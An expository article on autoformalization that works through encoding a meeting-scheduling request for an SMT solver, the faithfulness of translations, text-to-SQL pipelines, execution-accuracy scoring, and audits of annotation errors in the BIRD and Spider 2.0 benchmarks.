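# Translating natural-language requests into formal constraints before a model reasons

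## From a request to constraints a machine can check

Some computer systems answer a request in two stages. The first stage translates the request from ordinary language into a formal specification, which uses a language with exact rules of meaning to state what counts as an acceptable answer. The second stage works out an answer from the specification alone. Researchers call the translation autoformalization when a machine does it. The machine is now usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

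A specification is a set of constraints, each of which is one condition that an acceptable answer must meet. The translation layer is the component that writes the specification. The downstream reasoner is whatever then works on it (a database, a solver, or sometimes another language model).

Databases are the most familiar case. Suppose a company keeps its calendar entries in a table called `busy`, and an employee asks when Ann is busy on Monday. A database cannot run that sentence. It can run a query in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables:

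```sql
SELECT start_hour, end_hour FROM busy
WHERE person = 'Ann' AND day = 'Monday';
```

A database's schema is the list of its tables and columns, and a query can refer only to what is on that list. If no column records whether an appointment is firm or tentative, no query can select appointments on that basis. "Schema" is also used more loosely for any fixed vocabulary that a translation must keep to. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), for instance, sets up a "domain schema" of formal declarations for each collection of texts it translates.

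Other requests need a search through possibilities, and those go to a solver. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) splits the process into formalization, where a language model turns the question into a formula; decision, where a solver decides the formula; and narration, where a language model puts the verdict back into words. Working systems are more complicated. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) describes software that lets a chatbot call several solvers as tools. The model builds its specification one piece at a time, and the software checks each piece before accepting it, returning a precise error message if the piece is malformed. The solver then runs under a time limit. A review step compares the result with the original problem, and the user can change the request after seeing the answer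 and start again. The piece-by-piece check is good at catching broken code, but it doesn't catch a well-formed line with the wrong meaning.

### Ann and Bob's meeting

A user might write, "Find an hour on Monday for Ann and Bob. Ann is busy 9 to 12, Bob 13 to 16, the office is open 9 to 17."

The one unknown is the hour at which the meeting starts. Call it *s*. The request then comes down to three constraints:

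- 9 ≤ *s* ≤ 16, because the office opens at 9 and an hour's meeting has to end by 17.
- *s* ≥ 12, because Ann is busy until then. (A meeting that ended before 9 would also suit Ann, but the office is shut.)
- *s* ≤ 12 or *s* ≥ 16, because the meeting must either end by 13, when Bob's appointment begins, or start once it is over.

Bob's constraint leaves two cases. If *s* ≤ 12, Ann's constraint forces *s* = 12. If *s* ≥ 16, the office's closing time forces *s* = 16. The only solutions are 12 and 16.

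An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can do the same work. It is a program that decides whether constraints over numbers, truth values and similar objects can all hold together. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true, and the theory fixes what the symbols mean. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines the input language that most of these solvers share, describes the problem as checking whether a formula is satisfiable in the context of a background theory, not in general. Here the theory is integer arithmetic, so 12 is the number twelve and ≤ is the usual order. Without a theory, these symbols could mean anything, and "*s* ≥ 12 and *s* ≤ 11" would be satisfiable.

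In that language the request looks like this, with each operator written before the things it applies to and a comment after each semicolon:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LIA)                  ; integer arithmetic
(declare-const s Int)               ; start hour
(assert (and (<= 9 s) (<= s 16)))   ; office open 9 to 17
(assert (>= s 12))                  ; Ann busy 9 to 12
(assert (or (<= s 12) (>= s 16)))   ; Bob busy 13 to 16
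(check-sat)
(get-value (s))
```

Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, a guide to the company's solver Z3, explains the main commands. `declare-const` introduces an unknown of a given type, `assert` adds a formula to the solver's stack, and `check-sat` checks whether some interpretation makes every formula on the stack true. The first line of the script turns on value reporting, which `get-value` requires.

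The solver replies to `check-sat` with `sat` if it has found values that work, `unsat` if it has established that there are none, and `unknown` if the search was inconclusive, perhaps because time or memory ran out. Here the reply is `sat`, followed by either 12 or 16; the standard does not prescribe which. If the solver returns 12, one can check for other hours by adding `(assert (not (= s 12)))` and running it again, which gives 16. Excluding 16 as well gives `unsat`, so 12 and 16 are the only hours that work.

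### Why the solver does the reasoning

A language model could answer Ann and Bob directly, and it would very likely be right on a problem this small. But the only support for its answer would be more text. As Huang and Deng note, the model samples each step of its reasoning from a probability distribution, with no formal guarantee that one step follows from the last. A reader who wants to be sure of the answer therefore has to redo the reasoning.

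A solver's answer is much easier to check. If it returns *s* = 12, we can substitute 12 into each of the three constraints and confirm that all are true, without having to trust the solver. The reply `unsat` is harder to check because there is no value to try. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) makes this contrast and describes the usual remedy, a certificate. The solver writes a proof that no solution exists, and a small separate program checks it. The proof is short for the last query above, which excludes both 12 and 16. Either *s* ≤ 12 or *s* ≥ 16. In the first case Ann's constraint leaves only 12, and in the second closing time leaves only 16, but both values are excluded. In one common format for problems with only true-or-false variables, each step of the proof also names the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker never has to search and can stay small.

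Certificates matter because solvers are large programs with bugs. Philipp points out that some, including Z3, have wrongly reported `unsat`. So "exact" describes the procedure a solver is meant to carry out, and trust in a particular `unsat` should rest on a checked proof where one is available. The shared standard includes a command for requesting a proof, but Barrett and colleagues leave the proof's format to each solver.

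The same division of labour works for preferences. Suppose Ann would rather meet early. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) has a language model write hard constraints, which every schedule must meet, and preferences, which each carry a penalty if violated. The solver then looks for the schedule with the smallest total penalty. For Ann and Bob that would be 12. Like `unsat`, the claim that no better schedule exists can't be confirmed just by looking at the schedule.

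All of this depends on the solver finding the answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) assign the language model to encode the unknowns and constraints and the solver to find the values, and they describe how this division can fail. A model may work out the answer in its own reasoning, then write a program that merely prints it. For Ann and Bob, that program could be a single line, `print(12)`. Its output is correct, but the program did no search, so any error in the model's reasoning would have carried over into the output.

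Errors can also go undetected after the solver finishes, because a certificate covers the solver's verdict on a formula but not the sentence that reports it. This is Huang and Deng's main concern. If the solver returns 16 and the chatbot writes "6 p.m.", Bob arrives two hours late even though every formal check succeeded.

Language models are useful here because solvers accept only formal input, which few people can write. The tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026) quotes Freuder's 1997 summary of the promise of constraint programming: "The user states the problem, the computer solves it." Szeider sees stating the problem as the obstacle. Almost nobody who asks for a fair timetable, for example, can write the constraints that define "fair". *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a meeting-scheduling assistant, raises a related difficulty. Traditional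 optimization needs the full list of constraints before it starts, but people often discover what they want only when they see a proposal they dislike.

### When a translation is faithful

Nobody in the office also meets between 12 and 13, because everyone eats then. The request did not mention this, and the person who made it would probably have found it odd to do so.

The opening hours and the two appointments are stated constraints: the request puts them into words. The lunch break is an unstated constraint, one that the request takes for granted. In the solver's language it is one more line:

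```
(assert (or (<= s 11) (>= s 13)))   ; nobody meets 12 to 13
```

With this line the only solution is 16. Without it the solver may return 12, with a perfectly good check to back it up.

A faithful translation is a specification that accepts exactly the answers the requester would accept. The three-line version matches the request word for word, but it is unfaithful in this office. A translation can be unfaithful by omission, when it lacks a constraint the requester intended, or by invention, when it contains one the requester did not intend. When a solver reports that a problem has no solution, Szeider's reviewing program checks whether the specification encodes every constraint in the problem statement and whether it contains any "spurious" ones.

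Small changes to the specification move the answer a good deal:

| Specification | Start hours it accepts |
|---|---|
| The three stated constraints | 12, 16 |
| The same, with the lunch break | 16 |
| The same three, without Bob's appointment | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| The same three, plus an invented rule against starting after 15 | 12 |

A translation can also drop only part of a constraint. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, a paper on faulty translations of optimization problems, give the example of "exactly two" becoming "at most two", which loses the requirement of at least two. They also warn against judging a specification by its answer, since a missing constraint may make no difference in the case at hand. If 9 ≤ *s* is deleted from Ann and Bob's problem, the solutions are still 12 and 16, because Ann's constraint already rules out the early hours. But if the same specification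 is reused on a day when Ann is free, the solver may well propose 3 in the morning, or even hour −40, since *s* is just an integer.

A constraint that nobody asked for can go unnoticed in the same way. Declaring *s* as an integer assumes that meetings start on the hour. On this Monday the assumption makes no difference, because both gaps in the calendars are exactly an hour long. If Ann had been free from 11:30, it would have ruled out a good slot.

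A solver can only partly check whether a formula is faithful to a request. Given two formulas, an SMT solver can look for a value on which they disagree. For the formulas with and without the lunch break, it would find *s* = 12. It cannot compare a formula with an English sentence, because the sentence has no formal meaning until someone translates it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) therefore uses "faithful" for the intuitive notion of a correct translation. For example, *x* > 0 is a faithful translation of "*x* is positive" and *x* < 0 is not, which people who read formulas can see without a definition.

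### Misreadings, underspecified requests and things nobody mentioned

Translation errors have different causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest cause is misreading. "Bob 13 to 16" takes its verb from the clause about Ann, and a translator that misses this may read 13 to 16 as the hours when Bob is available. The solver then returns 13, 14 and 15, the three start times Bob cannot make. Or the translator writes *s* ≤ 17 for an office that closes at 17, which allows a meeting that ends at 18. In both cases, the request contains everything needed to correct the mistake, and someone who compares it with the specification clause by clause, checking for missing or added content, has a fair chance of finding the error.

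An underspecified request fits several specifications with different answers, and careful reading can't settle which one is meant. If someone sends the request about Ann and Bob early on a Monday, "Monday" might mean today or a week from today. The wording supports either, and the busy hours may differ between the two days. Liu and colleagues give a neater example with "positive", which people use loosely for both *x* > 0 and *x* ≥ 0. Both formulas are fair translations, but only the second allows *x* to be zero.

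Papers define underspecification differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and context together do not determine a single interpretation, and treats ambiguity as a property of the words alone. *LHAW* (2026) limits the term to requests that lack critical information and cannot succeed without it, and classes requests with several valid readings as ambiguous. The broader definition given above covers both kinds of request, since in both the translator has to ask or guess.

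A guess about what the speaker wants can do harm only if the speaker cares about the choice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, distinguishes between a speaker who expects the listener to infer a preference from context and one who has no preference, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". Likewise, the two solutions to the original problem, 12 and 16, don't show that the request was underspecified. The speaker asked for *an* hour, so a single specification that accepts both answers captures the request exactly.

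The request leaves out the lunch break because the speaker assumed it, so there is no ambiguous word to interpret or blank to fill in. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give to people living under severe restrictions, traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. A refugee without papers may ask how to feed a family without mentioning the law that limits the options, since that law is part of everyday life. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, hold that ordinary requests generally rest on unstated constraints that speakers expect their listeners to infer. For office meetings, Lawless and colleagues mention working hours, the difference in power between managers and their teams, and private commitments that aren't on the work calendar. A later section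 discusses whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which depends on a single unstated constraint.

Comparing the specification with the wording of the request does not help here and can do harm. Liu and colleagues built their clause-by-clause comparison for short statements about program code, where content that goes beyond the original is a warning sign. In the Ann and Bob example, the same test counts against the lunch line, even though that line is what makes the specification faithful. But a translator cannot simply add every plausible custom. In an office where people do meet over lunch, the added line wrongly rules out the 12 o'clock slot. The request is worded the same in both offices, so the translator cannot tell from the wording whether to include the line.

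## Turning database questions into SQL

Programs translated English questions into database queries decades before language models existed. A well-documented one is LUNAR, which W. A. Woods and colleagues built in the early 1970s to answer geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *solving the problem of meaning*, Woods recalls that NASA had a clean database of the first year's analyses and wanted geologists everywhere to be able to use it.

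Not knowing a database's vocabulary was as much of an obstacle as not knowing how to program. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) gives the example of a geologist who wants the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks. The database listed aluminum as `AL2O3` and those rocks as `TYPEAS`, codes a geologist had no reason to know.

### How LUNAR worked

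LUNAR had three parts. A parser with a general grammar of English worked out the structure of the sentence. A set of rules then turned that structure into a formal expression: each rule had a pattern to look for in the parsed sentence and a piece of the expression to write when the pattern matched. A retrieval program ran the finished expression against the data. A request for all samples that contain silicon came out like this:

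```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

Read from left to right, the expression goes through every X1 in the list of samples, keeps the ones that contain silicon, and prints each of them. It both defines which samples count as answers and serves as a program for finding them.

Much of Woods's work dealt with small words. When "the" came before a singular noun, LUNAR looked for exactly one matching object and reported a problem if it found none or several. It read a bare plural such as "samples" as "every sample" unless something else in the sentence changed that. To find out whether every sample contained silicon, it checked whether the table showed silicon for each one. A sample that nobody had tested for silicon would therefore count as having none (the closed-world assumption, which a later section discusses).

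At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as a badly coded dictionary entry, and 10% because of real difficulties in parsing or interpretation. People phrased their questions however they liked, with no instructions beforehand. But the questions were all about things in the database, and they excluded comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Woods adds that the system was never tested in regular use.

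LUNAR's grammar and the general form of its expressions did not depend on moon rocks. Woods had already used the same method on airline timetables, and then on the parser's own grammar, a database that nobody had designed for answering questions. But a new subject needed a new set of definitions, because a programmer had to define every predicate, class and constant as a piece of code. `CONTAIN`, for example, meant whatever its subroutine checked. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a main table of 13,000 chemical measurements, but if nobody had written a predicate for who collected a sample, no wording of that question could have worked.

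### From question to query in a current system

Current systems get the vocabulary as part of their input. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as follows. Given a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system should return

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

which is the SQL query *Q* that the model finds most probable given both. The same model can then work with a hospital's database in the morning and a shop's in the afternoon. The most probable query need not be the right one, though, and most of the machinery around the model is there to catch the cases where it isn't.

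*Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages: find the relevant columns, write several queries, repair the ones that fail, and vote. Dave and colleagues use a table called `Orders` to illustrate the question of how many orders a shop received in 2023. To show what each stage does, here are four invented rows for that table and a slightly harder question: how many *customers* placed an order in 2023?

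| order_id | customer_id | order_date | year | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2023-02-03 | 2023 | 40 |
| 2 | 17 | 2023-06-19 | 2023 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 2023-11-30 | 2023 | 60 |
| 4 | 31 | 2024-01-08 | 2024 | 15 |

**Schema linking** finds the tables and columns that a question needs. The shop's database might also have tables for products, suppliers and staff, and a large company's can have thousands of columns. The linker keeps what looks relevant, here `customer_id` and `year` in `Orders`. A mistake here is serious because if the linker drops `Orders`, the model that writes the query never receives it.

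**Writing candidates.** The model writes several queries instead of one. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), for instance, describes a system that collects up to 32 per question from a specialist model and general-purpose ones. Suppose we get three:

```sql
-- A
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
-- B
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
-- C
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
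```

Query A returns 2 because customers 17 and 22 ordered that year. Query B returns 3. Query C fails because the table has no column called `customer`.

**Repairing errors.** The system passes the database's error message back to the model, which changes `customer` to `customer_id`, making C the same as A.

The system groups the queries by their results and chooses the most common result. Two queries returned 2 and one returned 3, so it answers 2, which is correct.

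Query B is the dangerous one because it is valid SQL and returns a believable but wrong number. It counts customer 17 twice, so it gives the number of orders the shop received. The repair stage leaves it unchanged because it runs without an error. Only the vote removed it, and the vote works only while most candidates are right. If the model had left out `DISTINCT` in two of its three attempts, the system would have returned 3 with the same level of agreement.

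Few systems use every stage. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, list thirteen other methods from the top thirty on BIRD, a leading benchmark. Ten link the schema as a separate step, eight revise queries after running them, seven choose among candidates, and only two do all three.

### What execution accuracy measures

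Researchers score such a system against an official SQL query for each question, written by human annotators and usually called the gold query. The most common measure, execution accuracy, is the percentage of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the gold query. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), BIRD's scorer runs both queries on the same database, turns each result into an unordered set of rows, and counts the system's query as correct if and only if the two sets are identical.

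Comparing results makes sense because people can write the same query in many ways, and comparing the SQL text would reject most of them. But this rule compares results on only one database at one point in time. On the four rows above, query B returns 3 where the official query returns 2, so B fails. In a shop where nobody ordered twice in 2023, both would return the same number and B would pass despite the same mistake.

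Converting the results to sets loses more information. If the question is *which* customers ordered in 2023, a query without `DISTINCT` might return 17, 17 and 22. The set contains only 17 and 22, so the test doesn't catch the missing `DISTINCT`. Sets also discard row order, so a query that should list customers from the biggest spender down passes if it returns the right customers in any order. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) gives the whole test from BIRD's official script as `set(pred) == set(gold)`.

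Zhu and Choi studied training in which a model earns a reward whenever its query returns the same result as the official query. They found an average false-positive rate of 32.8%, where a false positive is a query with the wrong meaning that earns the reward anyway. One remedy is to run both queries on several databases with different contents, since two queries that mean different things are unlikely to return the same results on all of them.

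Execution accuracy can also mark valid answers wrong. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that a request for a list of customers could properly return their IDs, their names, or both, but a scorer with one official query accepts only one of these. Their software allows several official queries per question and offers a looser measure that tolerates extra or missing columns. They also find that research groups implement execution accuracy differently, for example in how they treat empty results, so two published percentages may not be directly comparable.

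The more serious problem is an official query that is itself wrong. Then the scorer fails the system that got the question right.

### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Three benchmarks have shaped the field. Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas. It tests systems on databases they have not seen in training, which LUNAR could not have attempted without a programmer. Spider now leaves little room to measure improvement, because an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 91.2%.

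BIRD, a benchmark from 2023, is closer to real database work. The project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 questions over 95 databases with 33.4 gigabytes of data, much of it left as untidy as the organizers found it. Many questions come with a written hint that makes an unstated constraint explicit. For a question about loans, the hint might be that the account holder has to be the owner, so the model needs to add `account.type = 'OWNER'`. Hints made a large difference to early models. In March 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.30% on the test questions with them and 26.77% without.

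Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the BIRD benchmark, which has been the target since. GPT-4 reached 54.89% in July 2023, and the best system a year later reached 71.83%. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80.04% for Google's Gemini-SQL2, which Google called first place, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. However, a November 2026 survey by Dave and colleagues gives the best published test result as 81.67%, from a multi-stage system called Agentar-Scale-SQL. The difference may be due to BIRD's separate track for single trained models, which Google Cloud says restricts elaborate preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks. Zhu and colleagues put the top leaderboard score at 82% in August 2026, about 11 points below the human score.

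Spider 2.0 uses the databases of large companies, which often have more than 1,000 columns, and queries that can run past 100 lines. It began with 632 problems. XLANG Lab's official site, *Spider 2.0*, now divides the benchmark into separate settings, the best known of which is Spider 2.0-Snow, with 547 questions on the Snowflake cloud database. *Spider 2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that an o1-preview agent solved only 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. Some systems that did respectably on BIRD solved almost none of the tasks. CHESS, for example, scored 1.28% with GPT-4o on the Snow leaderboard.

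By the end of May 2026, the best score on Snow was 90.31%, from a system called Native mini, and the next best was 86.28%. That is a large rise in about a year and a half, but it is less convincing because XLANG Lab published the correct results for all the questions in December 2024 so that teams could score themselves. BIRD keeps its test answers hidden. A team working on Snow can check each change to its system against the answers, so it can end up adapting to their peculiarities, including mistakes.

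### Auditing the official answers

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports an audit of benchmark mistakes by a group at the University of Illinois. The group examined BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question selection from BIRD's public development set, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose official SQL was public.

The audit began with a language-model agent built on OpenAI's o3. For each question, the agent could run up to 30 test queries on the database before reporting what, if anything, was wrong. Two of the four researchers then judged every flagged case independently, and all four discussed any disagreement. This human check mattered because the researchers upheld only 228 of the 274 BIRD questions that the agent flagged. They then looked for the same kinds of mistake elsewhere in the same databases, and for BIRD they added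 errors that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

They found faults in 263 of 498 distinct BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of 121 Snow questions (62.8%). Arcwise's audit of the same BIRD questions had found faults in 32.3%. One question can have several faults, so the columns below add up to more than those totals.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query contradicts the wording | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range and the query includes them |
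| The query misuses the data or schema | 152 | 44 | Each event has several budget rows and the query fails to add them up |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | A Formula 1 driver who finished a lap behind counts as not having finished |
| The question or the required output is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a "diagnosis" column and the question could mean either |

The last row affects what the headline figure means, because an ambiguous question counts as an error even if its official query reflects one reasonable reading. The researchers later published a fully corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev. According to Zhu and Choi, it changes 88 questions, 97 hints, and the official SQL for 132 of the 498 questions (26.5%). The share of official queries that needed changing is therefore about a quarter, not half, though that is still high for an answer key.

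The Snow figure applies to an older version of that benchmark. Its maintainers updated the official queries in October 2025, after the Illinois group had taken its copy.

#### The K-12 question

One of the faulty BIRD questions asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Its hint says that state special schools are those with the code `DOC = 31`, and that grades 1 through 12 means "K-12". Slightly tidied, the official query is:

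```sql
SELECT s.School
FROM frpm AS f
JOIN schools AS s ON f.CDSCode = s.CDSCode
WHERE s.DOC = 31
ORDER BY f."Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query joins two tables by school code, keeps the state special schools, sorts them by enrollment from largest to smallest, and returns the name of the first school. It runs, but the K-12 enrollment column it sorts by includes kindergartners, whom the question leaves out.

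Suppose one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and a second has 280, 10 of them in kindergarten. The official query picks the first school. But the first has 240 pupils in grades 1 through 12 and the second has 270, so the correct answer is the second. With numbers like these, a system that recognized that K-12 includes kindergarten would be marked wrong, while one that followed the hint would be marked right.

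A translation layer should normally follow the hint, which is meant to supply what the question leaves out. Here the hint contradicts the question, and noticing this requires knowledge of American schools that neither one contains.

#### Scoring sixteen systems again

To see whether such faults affect the rankings, the Illinois group drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected every error they found. They changed 48 of the questions. In 41 cases they corrected the official SQL, and in six they also added rows to the database so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by chance. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

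Scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to each system's original score. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second place to eleventh, although the system had not changed.

In 12 cases, correcting only the official SQL changed CHESS's answer from being marked wrong to being marked right, and in 11 of those its original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had made the mistake in query B above by counting rows without `DISTINCT`. SFT CodeS-15B lost two points after the correction because it had made the same mistake as the annotators and had been getting credit for it.

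Jin and Zhu summarize the effect with rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the 100 original questions and the full development set was 0.85, so the sample represents the full set well. The correlation between the original and corrected versions of the same 100 questions was 0.32.

The second correlation, 0.32, is quite uncertain. With only 16 systems, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, and with 100 questions, a single answer changes a system's score by a full percentage point. The true correlation could be moderately strong, but even 0.7 would be low for two rankings of the same systems on what should be the same questions. The old table was therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a system.

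In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, a paper from Google, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) check SQL queries by translating them back into English to compare with the original question, and by running them on a small made-up database where the right answer is easy to work out. When they applied these checks to Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, they traced more than two-thirds of a text-to-SQL system's apparent failures to faulty official answers.

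### What the scores are worth

None of these audits covered the questions behind BIRD's official leaderboard, which come from a separate test set of 1,789 questions that BIRD's organizers keep hidden and run themselves. We therefore can't assume that the 52.8% figure applies to that set.

Indirect evidence about the accuracy of BIRD's test set is mixed. Zhu and colleagues checked about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and found the official SQL wrong in 52.1%, so the test set probably contains some errors too. But independent experts scored 92.96% on the test set, which would be very unlikely if half of its official answers gave wrong results, unless the experts shared the annotators' assumptions. *LuthorSQL* (2026) provides another hint that the test and development sets differ. It describes a model that scored 68.03% on the hidden test set and 59.39% on the development set. The model's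 developers cannot explain the 8.64-point gap without seeing the test answers, but either cleaner or easier test questions would produce such a gap.

Agentar-Scale-SQL's lead over Gemini-SQL2, 81.67% to 80.04%, is about 29 questions out of 1,789. Even a modest rate of faulty answers could produce or erase a lead that small. The climb from 39% to 82% in three and a half years is far too large to explain this way, and nobody disputes that the systems have improved greatly.

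Zhu and Choi, from the same Illinois group, trained a model on 2,500 BIRD training questions that SQL experts had checked, correcting 61% of them. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes queries and software rewards the good ones. They had already found that matching the reference query's results was an unreliable sign of a good query, so they also checked whether the model's query was equivalent to the reference. They also found that trained models tended to ignore the hints and rely on prior assumptions about the subject, so they added a reward for using the hints.

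The result, ReViSQL, has no schema linking and no repair stage. It writes 16 queries and picks an answer from the largest group that agree. It scored 94.2% on the fully corrected BIRD Mini-Dev, and 93.0% on a version with corrected SQL but the original flawed questions and hints. Both scores are at or above the human 92.96%, though the human figure comes from different, uncorrected questions, so the comparison is approximate. Zhu and colleagues also report that ReViSQL beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12 to 15% of their cost. A good part of the 11-point gap on BIRD's leaderboard seems to have come from bad answers in the training data, and possibly in the test.

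### What the schema supplies

Database questions suit translation better than most requests, mainly because of the schema. LUNAR's builders had to write a vocabulary by hand, but a modern database's schema already provides a closed one. Query C used a name outside that vocabulary, so it failed immediately with an error that showed what to fix. The office in the lunch example had no such list, so a translator could not look up whether people there meet between 12 and 13.

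The schema also gives values a type, such as whole number, date or text, which determines how the database compares them, so a wrong type can give a wrong answer. One BIRD question is about who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but its database stores lap times as text. Sorted as text, a lap of 11 minutes comes before one of 2 minutes, because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the original data was long enough to expose the problem, so the Illinois researchers added one of just over 11 minutes.

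Finally, a query produces a result that people can look at. If a list of schools includes a district office, someone who knows the area may well spot it. If the answer is a single number, there is nothing to spot, and the best one can do is ask to see the rows behind it. Alrashed and colleagues warn that wrong results are often plausible enough for people to act on them. They suggest that a system should decline to answer when its checks raise doubts, and their checks caught 64% of the errors of a leading text-to-SQL system. (It could also ask the user what they meant, which is the subject of the next section.)

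Even with a closed vocabulary, the translator still has to work out which words a question needs. In BIRD's database of California schools, a column called `rtype` separates schools from school districts, and a query about schools should include `rtype = 'S'`. The annotators had labelled the column "unuseful", and the auditors found five queries that left the condition out. The questions referred to "schools" in the ordinary way, without explicitly excluding districts.

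Most of Zhu and Choi's checklist for official queries covers details that the person asking may not have considered, such as whether the query properly handles ties, duplicates and missing values. Someone who asks which school has the most pupils has probably not thought about what to do if two schools have the same number, or if one never reported its enrollment. SQL can express any of the possible choices, but a query has to implement one of them even if the person asking never specified which.

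## Database questions that leave out what the query needs

A user who asks a database system to "rank the products" has given neither a criterion nor a direction. The example comes from Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study of underspecified database questions. Suppose a shop's `products` table has these three invented rows:

| name | units_sold | price |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 500 | 2 |
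| Lamp | 40 | 30 |
| Desk | 4 | 200 |

Here are two ways to rank them:

```sql
-- by units sold
SELECT name FROM products ORDER BY units_sold DESC;
-- by revenue
SELECT name FROM products ORDER BY units_sold * price DESC;
```

The first query returns Pen, Lamp, Desk. The second returns Lamp, Pen, Desk, because lamps brought in $1,200, pens $1,000 and desks $800. Both queries use only existing columns and run without error. Changing `DESC` to `ASC` gives two more readings, which might suit a shopkeeper who wants to know what to stop selling. The schema doesn't show which reading the user meant.

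More precise wording can still leave a choice open. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) discusses a request for films' "average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging their daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. Someone who asks for this figure may not know there are two ways to calculate it.

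*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) classifies a question by how many non-equivalent queries answer it correctly, given the database and any background knowledge. Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database. A question is ambiguous if it has two or more such queries and unanswerable if it has none. In the paper's example of a university database, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" might mean this month or this year. A request for the administrative staff is unanswerable because no table records them. "List the students in my department" also counts as ambiguous because each department gives a different query, but the user can easily say which department they mean.

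### BIRD-Interact

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, built a benchmark in which a system has to obtain missing information through conversation. Their annotators started with complete database tasks and removed details from them, producing a full set of 600 tasks and a lite set of 300. Most of the gaps they made are of three kinds:

- **Intent.** The wording is vague, as in "elderly people" with no age. The missing condition might be `age > 80`.
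- **Implementation.** The aim is clear but a detail of the calculation is open, such as the number of decimal places or how to rank ties.
- **Missing domain knowledge.** The annotators deleted definitions from the documents that come with the database. In a museum's database, for example, "urgent care" depends on a vulnerability score, which in turn depends on other measures. Without the score's definition, the system can't get from the request to the columns.

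For each gap, the annotators recorded the piece of SQL that fills it. A language model plays the user. When the system asks a question, the model first classifies it as being about a recorded gap, about some other detail of the correct query, or off limits, such as a request for the SQL itself. It then writes a reply from the relevant piece of SQL, or refuses if the question is off limits. Simulated users without the classification step mishandled up to 67.4% of the off-limits questions, and adding the step cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%.

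Huo and colleagues compared the simulator with people by having human experts play the user for seven systems on 100 tasks. The systems' success rates with the simulator and with the experts had a correlation of 0.84, which is encouraging, but an estimate from only seven systems is imprecise. The simulator also has access to the correct query, whereas a real user may start with only a vague goal.

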